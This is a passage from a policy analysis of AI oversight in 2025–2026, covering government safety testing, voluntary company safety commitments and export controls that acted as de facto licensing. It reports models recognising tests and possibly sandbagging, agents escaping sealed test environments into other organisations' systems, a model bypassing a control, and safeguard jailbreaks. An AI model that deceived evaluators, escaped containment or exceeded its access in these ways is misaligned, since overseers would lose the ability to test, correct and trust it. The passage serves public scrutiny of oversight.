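The most solid results of joint testing are repaired flaws, especially where the testers attacked again after the repair, as UK AISI did with OpenAI. A repair shows that one known attack no longer works, but not that the model is safe. UK AISI has so far always succeeded in finding jailbreaks, which is good reason to expect that other attacks would still work.

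More time and computing power can reveal abilities that a short test misses. In one experiment, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a model without changing the model. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The third joint exercise found almost no benefit from doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, but UK AISI warned that this might not hold for stronger models. In mid-2026 it reported that raising such limits did change measured ability.

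Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, a problem that more time does not necessarily solve. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an agent in a sealed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of its research. An agent that knows this much might behave well only while officials are watching. As of December 2025 AISI had not caught a model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, unprompted, but its detection methods became less accurate on a complex task. A high score on a dangerous skill is therefore better evidence than a low one, because a failed attack is easier to fake than a successful one.

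Running these tests also carries risks. OpenAI and UK AISI have both disclosed that some evaluations caused real security incidents in 2026.

The public sees only a selection of the results. In December 2025, UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had until then shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies. The trends report itself does not name the two systems in the jailbreak comparison, so a hospital choosing a supplier can't tell which one was jailbroken in 10 minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which flaws to describe in their own accounts, and nearly all of those had already led to a fix. Withholding unrepaired flaws is responsible, but it also prevents the public from knowing how many flaws a company decided not to fix.

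There is very little evidence that a joint test has changed a decision to release a model. Neither company's account mentions delaying, restricting or cancelling a launch because of what the government testers found. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while UK AISI was still testing their safeguards. Anthropic's redesign comes closest, but it changed the protection around the models and, as far as the company has said, did not affect whether or when the models were released. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, but through export controls, not an access agreement.

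The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot went on to release them. American developers may have postponed launches after a bad result without saying so, since a company has little reason to advertise that its product failed a government test. CAISI and UK AISI could show whether this has happened, without naming any model, by publishing how often developers changed their release plans after a test. Neither appears to have done so.

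## Public safety commitments by companies

Governments can obtain voluntary commitments from companies in weeks, without a vote in parliament. The companies decide how to carry out these commitments and face no legal penalty for breaking them.

A company's safety promise is stronger when it is specific enough for two readers to agree on whether the company kept it, outsiders can see the evidence, someone is responsible for checking, and it states what happens after a breach. A promise to advance safety research is weak because almost any published paper would satisfy it. A promise to hire an outside auditor by a certain date is much more specific, although outsiders would still have to find out what the auditor examined.

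### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to study AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and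 cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best existing model. A company could therefore sign without promising anything about the products it was already selling.

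Some of the promises, such as paying for reports of flaws, were easy to judge. Others were too broad to judge. For example, companies would "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and to protecting children. Protecting children could mean anything from blocking abusive images to monitoring how young people use a chatbot. Only the promise on public reporting obliged a company to publish anything. The White House set up no way to monitor progress and no penalty for breaking a promise. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the promises remained in place.

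### How well the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

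The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the group that signed in September averaged under 45.

Scores also varied widely between promises. Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, but companies whose models do not generate either received the points automatically. The other eight companies averaged 84 per cent. The promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws averaged 34 per cent. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The paper gives this average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but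 the company scores it reports average 17 per cent.

All 16 companies earned credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American testing institute. More important for government testing, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing non-public information with the government, both through their access agreements. By the end of 2024, about 17 months after the first companies signed, public commitments had therefore led to little visible information sharing with officials except under negotiated agreements.

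These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it. The scoring could also be generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done if they had not signed.

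Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had tried a simpler method in 2024. She asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed more progress on attacking models to find flaws and on watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public, which largely matches their own results.

### Seoul, China and New Delhi

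At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. The signatories included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

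The Seoul commitments were stronger than those of 2023 because they included a deadline, a document that outsiders could read and a condition for stopping. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published full safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no official body was responsible for settling the dispute.

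In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an association with close government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find flaws, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their systems. These commitments are closer to the American ones of 2023 than to the Seoul commitments, with their thresholds. To check whether the companies keep their promises, outsiders depend on what the companies and the alliance choose to publish.

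Foreign and Indian developers made two narrower promises at India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026, neither of which limits the release of a dangerous model. They said they would share anonymous, aggregated data on how people use AI, which could help governments study its effect on jobs. They also promised better evaluations across languages and cultures.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

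On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not on the list. xAI had not joined those commitments.

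The main text fits on one page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of it. Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, in areas such as hacking, biological security and chemical threats. They should also stop the model from breaking into computer systems.
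2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a model in a sealed test finds a way onto the internet, the controls should detect and stop it. If they fail, the internal team should find out why and make sure engineers fix them. The auditor can then check the repair, and the board committee should hear about the failure even if managers would prefer to keep it quiet.

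Such failures had already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the companies had many of the recommended controls before they signed. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed one of these controls. The Accord's value therefore depends largely on whether the other three layers catch failures that the first layer misses.

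An external auditor who finds that a company's controls work as intended has not shown that the model is safe, because the controls may miss a danger that nobody anticipated. The published terms do not appear to require companies to release the auditor's findings. They also give government testers no part in any of the four layers, although the president signed the document.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for leaving open who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could say it had kept the promise whether it hired a demanding evaluator with wide access or gave a narrow brief to the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who is qualified, but the gap is plain from the Accord's text.

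The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...", which leaves legislation possible without committing anyone to support it. They promised to carry out the steps whether or not a law required it.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The president also told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". This is an awkward argument for self-policing because the third layer depends on outsiders getting into the models.

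Amodei and Zuckerberg, two of the signatories, called the result "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### What has happened since

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An incident involving Anthropic prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model in testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). In mid-October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility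 will not be tolerated".

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met all six companies. SpaceX has replaced xAI, which it had acquired, among the six. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, and that by 31 January 2027 it would have minimum internal standards for those controls.

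The wording on boards is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be ready, so an auditor may start work with little to audit against. If the company then asks that auditor to help write the standards, that request creates the conflict of interest that Desai describes. Hiring early could still be sensible if the auditor spends the first month learning how the systems work.

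By early December the signatories had agreed on deadlines, but none had passed. Some outside scrutiny of the kind the third layer describes was already under way, including METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year, but those visits should not be credited to the Accord.

None of the five sets of promises carries a penalty of its own. They differ in how specific they are and who can check them.

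| Promises | How specific | What outsiders can check | Who has the job of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Mixed; some very vague | Whatever companies publish | Nobody |
| Seoul, 2024 | A published framework by a set date, with thresholds the company chooses | The framework, but little of how the company applies it | Mainly the company |
| China, December 2024 | General safety practices | Whatever companies and the alliance publish | No independent checker apparent |
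| New Delhi, 2026 | Two areas of work | Any data and evaluations that companies publish | No independent checker apparent |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Four layers, with dates added in December | Whether a company announces a team, an auditor and a timetable | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee |

### Can promises without penalties change conduct?

Wang and colleagues describe several ways a voluntary scheme can fail. A company can stay out, sign and do nothing, carry out only the convenient parts, or act in ways nobody can verify. The public may still believe that something has changed because the company signed. Even a company that means well may struggle if keeping the promise is expensive and its rivals do not make the same effort.

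Leading developers could slow down at any time, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from Trump among the obstacles to slowing down together. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

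OpenAI's record is a good example for critics. On the day its president signed the Accord, The New York Times reported that senior managers had dismissed staff concerns about safety, as Basu recounts. Months later, the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI scored highest in the study of the 2023 commitments, but it missed five indicators, including the one on empowering its trust and safety teams. An internal team of the kind the Accord describes will achieve little if executives can overrule its warnings without consequences.

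One argument for public commitments is that they set norms. The six highest scorers in the study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such commitments. They averaged 74 per cent, against about 40 for the rest. But they are also among the richest developers, with more staff to write and publish safety documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the promises better. The scores are therefore weak evidence that signing changed companies' behaviour. A norm may still help in ways that are harder to measure. For example, an employee who objects to a rushed launch could point to the company's signed promise.

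There is better evidence that lawmakers copy voluntary promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, the central idea of the Seoul commitments. The European Union's code of practice uses a similar idea. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI has since proposed a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws. A company that already keeps a promise may have good reason to want its rivals bound by it too.

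Promises can also delay a law. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked and Trump opposes federal legislation. If officials can answer any proposed statute by pointing to six signatures, the line about codifying the steps may never lead to a law.

A regulator may also be able to punish a broken promise under existing law. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC has long applied this to broken privacy promises. Facebook settled such charges in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. To establish deception, the FTC generally must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

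A false statement that an independent auditor had checked a model's controls could meet the legal test for deception, particularly if business customers had relied on it. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce because people can disagree about what "robust" means. This gives companies a reason to make as few precise promises as possible. Because deception law punishes the false statement rather than the danger itself, a company that openly admitted it had no auditor would also be safe from this charge.

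The FTC chairman's place on the task force could help or hinder such a case. He will know what the companies promised and when, but he will also have helped oversee the arrangement he might later have to enforce. Private lawsuits do not depend on him. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball reports that the suit is based on a computer-crime law. The claimants are suing over what the models did, regardless of what the company had promised.

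## When voluntary review works like a licence

No American law requires a developer to get permission before it releases an AI model. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launching them, and OpenAI agreed to limit the initial release of its next model to partners the government had approved. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls this de facto licensing, meaning that developers cannot safely release a model without permission, even though the law does not require it.

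A licence has four parts: a duty to ask before acting, a standard to meet, an authority that decides whether the applicant has met it, and a penalty for going ahead without approval. Learner drivers, for example, have to apply for a licence and pass a test whose rules they can read beforehand. An examiner decides whether they pass, and the police can fine anyone who drives without a licence. Without the penalty, the test would in effect be optional. If the rules were not published, learners would still need the examiner's approval but would not know how to prepare.

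### Executive Order 14409

President Trump nearly signed a stricter order in May 2026. That draft gave the government 90 days of access to new models before any wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, but Trump decided not to sign it. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* reports that technology leaders had already gathered at the White House for a signing ceremony. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

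The signed order sets out a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified set of tests, or benchmarks, that measure how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. The NSA's director decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
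3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the White House text, the 30 days end with the release to partners, so the public launch could come weeks later. But Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes Wired's description of the finished framework, in which the 30 days end with the public release. Outsiders can't check which account is right because the government has not published the framework.

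The order's threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also warns that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. Some of its tasks resemble those in President Biden's rescinded 2023 order on AI.

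Section 3 of the order ends with a clause that bars officials from reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the release of AI models. The clause applies only to Section 3, although a White House official later cited it as a bar on any such requirement. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including one that controls exports.

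On its own, the order does not create a licence. Developers have no duty to ask for a review and face no penalty if they don't. The NSA's director decides whether the order covers a model, but not whether the company may release it. A model that exceeds the threshold qualifies for review, and the order does not state what result the review must produce.

### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking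 Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release. The government does not appear to have confirmed this.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it not to let any foreign national use either model without an export licence, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real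 time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. The company learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

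Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from foreign spies. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and officials could reasonably worry that a bypass with a harmless result might lead to a more dangerous one.

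Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the original safeguards and a later version and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI does not appear to have published its assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the department overruled its own testers or had other evidence.

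The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote a second letter allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign employees to work on it. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, though only to organisations that officials had vetted. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said in a statement that the department had "worked diligently" to keep America in the lead on AI while protecting its security (Fortune, 2026).

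On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that exports no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July, and Mythos 5 became available again to a set of American organisations.

Anthropic had to make changes first. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one did, so ordinary customers bear part of the cost. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security problems proactively, DW reported. The company published four commitments of its own:

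- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

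These may not be the full terms, because the specific commitments in Lutnick's letter remain undisclosed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. In the letter, the department reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The commitments that Anthropic describes as cooperation therefore carry a possible penalty, unlike the public promises companies made to the White House in 2023.

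### Was the export order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it privately tell a company that a product needs an export licence because it might reach foreign military intelligence. Officials have used such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

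Applying them to an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, raises three main doubts:

- The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Fable 5's customers used it in just this way. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think it lacks that power now.
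- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world.

Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the directive raised important questions for American AI as a whole (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The controls ended a week after Legion sued, apparently before any court had ruled on them, so the next developer to receive such a directive will not know whether it is valid.

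Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not conducted a review and that none was necessary. Ordinary export licence applications go to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies when it should be writing rules that apply equally to everyone.

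### The first release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

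OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company gave around 20 companies a preview of the model on 26 June, and that the government had approved each one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff in a memo that approval would work "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. Most product licences, by contrast, let a company sell to anyone once it has met the standard.

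Fortune noted that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It had accepted the limits because it saw them as the surest route to a broad release.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed that phrase in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official said "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies".

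### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they had met the deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the administration presented the framework to staff from leading companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the text and that only participating companies would see the details.

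What the public knows of the framework comes mostly from people briefed at those meetings. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they described its main terms:

- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly.
- It excludes open models and does not restrict them once they are public.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
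- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine something close to what the public would use, but the company would have little time to fix a serious fault before its planned launch.

The exclusion of open models is the biggest gap. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but an American developer could avoid the review by releasing an open model, whose weights nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately argued that open models were good for American innovation, according to a New York Times report quoted by Techdirt. Some feared that tighter rules would lock in the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding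 AI Framework to Open Models* that administration officials had told industry they were considering whether to include open models later.

Chinese developers are also outside the framework in practice. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

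Smaller American companies complained instead that they did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A start-up that was not at the White House meeting can't tell whether its next model needs a review. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that in September even better-connected sources still did not know what counted as a covered frontier model, and one summed up the definition as officials telling companies "you know what I mean". The sources also did not know how to approach the government or who would examine the models.

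### The lawsuit over secrecy

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal basis. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under the same executive order, through which agencies and companies share information about software flaws and repair them. The group sued on 1 September.

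Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the order called for classifying only the method for measuring hacking ability. An unnamed White House official had seemed to accept that the framework itself was unclassified, telling reporters that this did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and argued that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, and that a company left out of the trusted partners cannot find out why. Independent evaluators cannot tell whether the review looks for failures like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

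Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September as part of an agreement with the government, but got nothing from it. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the accompanying index:

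| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cyber law, confidential business information |

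When officials withhold a document for national security under this act, they normally do so on the basis that it is classified. That seems to conflict with the August remark. The government may have classified the text later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show criminals and foreign spies whom to attack, and the government says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists. It is harder to see how publishing the steps of the review or the criteria for choosing partners would harm national security. The government nevertheless maintained that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

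The government cited the draft order of 24 May, which it also withheld, as the legal basis for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds. None appears to have followed by early December, and the framework remains unpublished.

### The case for calling it licensing

The argument that the American system is de facto licensing depends on four premises:

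1. The government can take a leading model off the market within hours.
2. Officials have linked that power to the voluntary review.
3. A developer can't work out alone which releases are safe from it.
4. Going through the review is the most obvious way to reduce the danger.

If all four are true, a careful developer will ask before releasing a frontier model even though no law requires it.

The Anthropic case established the first premise in practice, whatever a court might have decided about the law. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it. Another company might go to court, but while it waited for a decision it would have to risk heavy penalties or leave its product offline.

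Kessler gave the best evidence for the second premise at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignored the order's process, and that the industry now knew this. He did not promise to use those tools on every company that skipped the review, but a developer's lawyers would be foolish to ignore such a remark from the head of the export-control bureau.

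The third premise is also well supported. The threshold for a covered model is classified, the framework is unpublished and Lutnick's first letter set no technical standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. Anthropic warned that if officials recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. The warning is plausible, because by late 2025 UK AISI had found even universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The government had restricted Fable 5 even though, according to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak in it by 30 June.

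Anthropic's experience casts doubt on the fourth premise. The company had given the government access before the launch and may have had its approval, but it still received the letter three days later. A driver who has passed the test can normally rely on the licence, whereas a developer that goes through the voluntary review gains goodwill and an early warning of officials' concerns, but no assurance that they won't intervene. Developers therefore have much of the burden of a licence without its main benefit, which does not make the system any more voluntary.

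The administration's denial is formally correct about GPT-5.6, since no public order required OpenAI to limit the release and the company itself called the arrangement voluntary. But OpenAI agreed less than two weeks after its rival had to withdraw its best models, and a request carries more weight at such a moment. The denial does not fit Anthropic's case at all, because for 18 days the company literally needed a licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5.

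| Part of a licence | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to ask | None | Yes, for access by any foreign national | No legal duty; the White House made a request |
| Standard to meet | A classified threshold for review, but no pass mark | None stated in advance | None published |
| Authority that decides | NSA's director, on coverage only | Commerce secretary | Officials approved the first partners; the White House denies approving the public launch |
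| Penalty | None | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated, but Anthropic's case was fresh |

The withheld messages to AI companies may be further evidence. According to the government's index, they named partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before its release, and they continued for weeks after the framework was complete. But the order provides for companies and officials to choose partners together, so the messages may only record what both sides had agreed.

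There appears to be no public case of a leading American developer releasing a closed frontier model without any review and suffering no consequences. Such a case would be a clear counterexample, though the secrecy about who takes part would make it hard to recognise. For now, "de facto licensing" fairly describes the position of a few American companies with the most advanced closed models, but not that of developers that publish their weights or companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

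People can call the system a licence without objecting to it. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but complained that Lutnick's letter met none of those conditions. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make testing compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how Anthropic's treatment affects other companies' willingness to comply.

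### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

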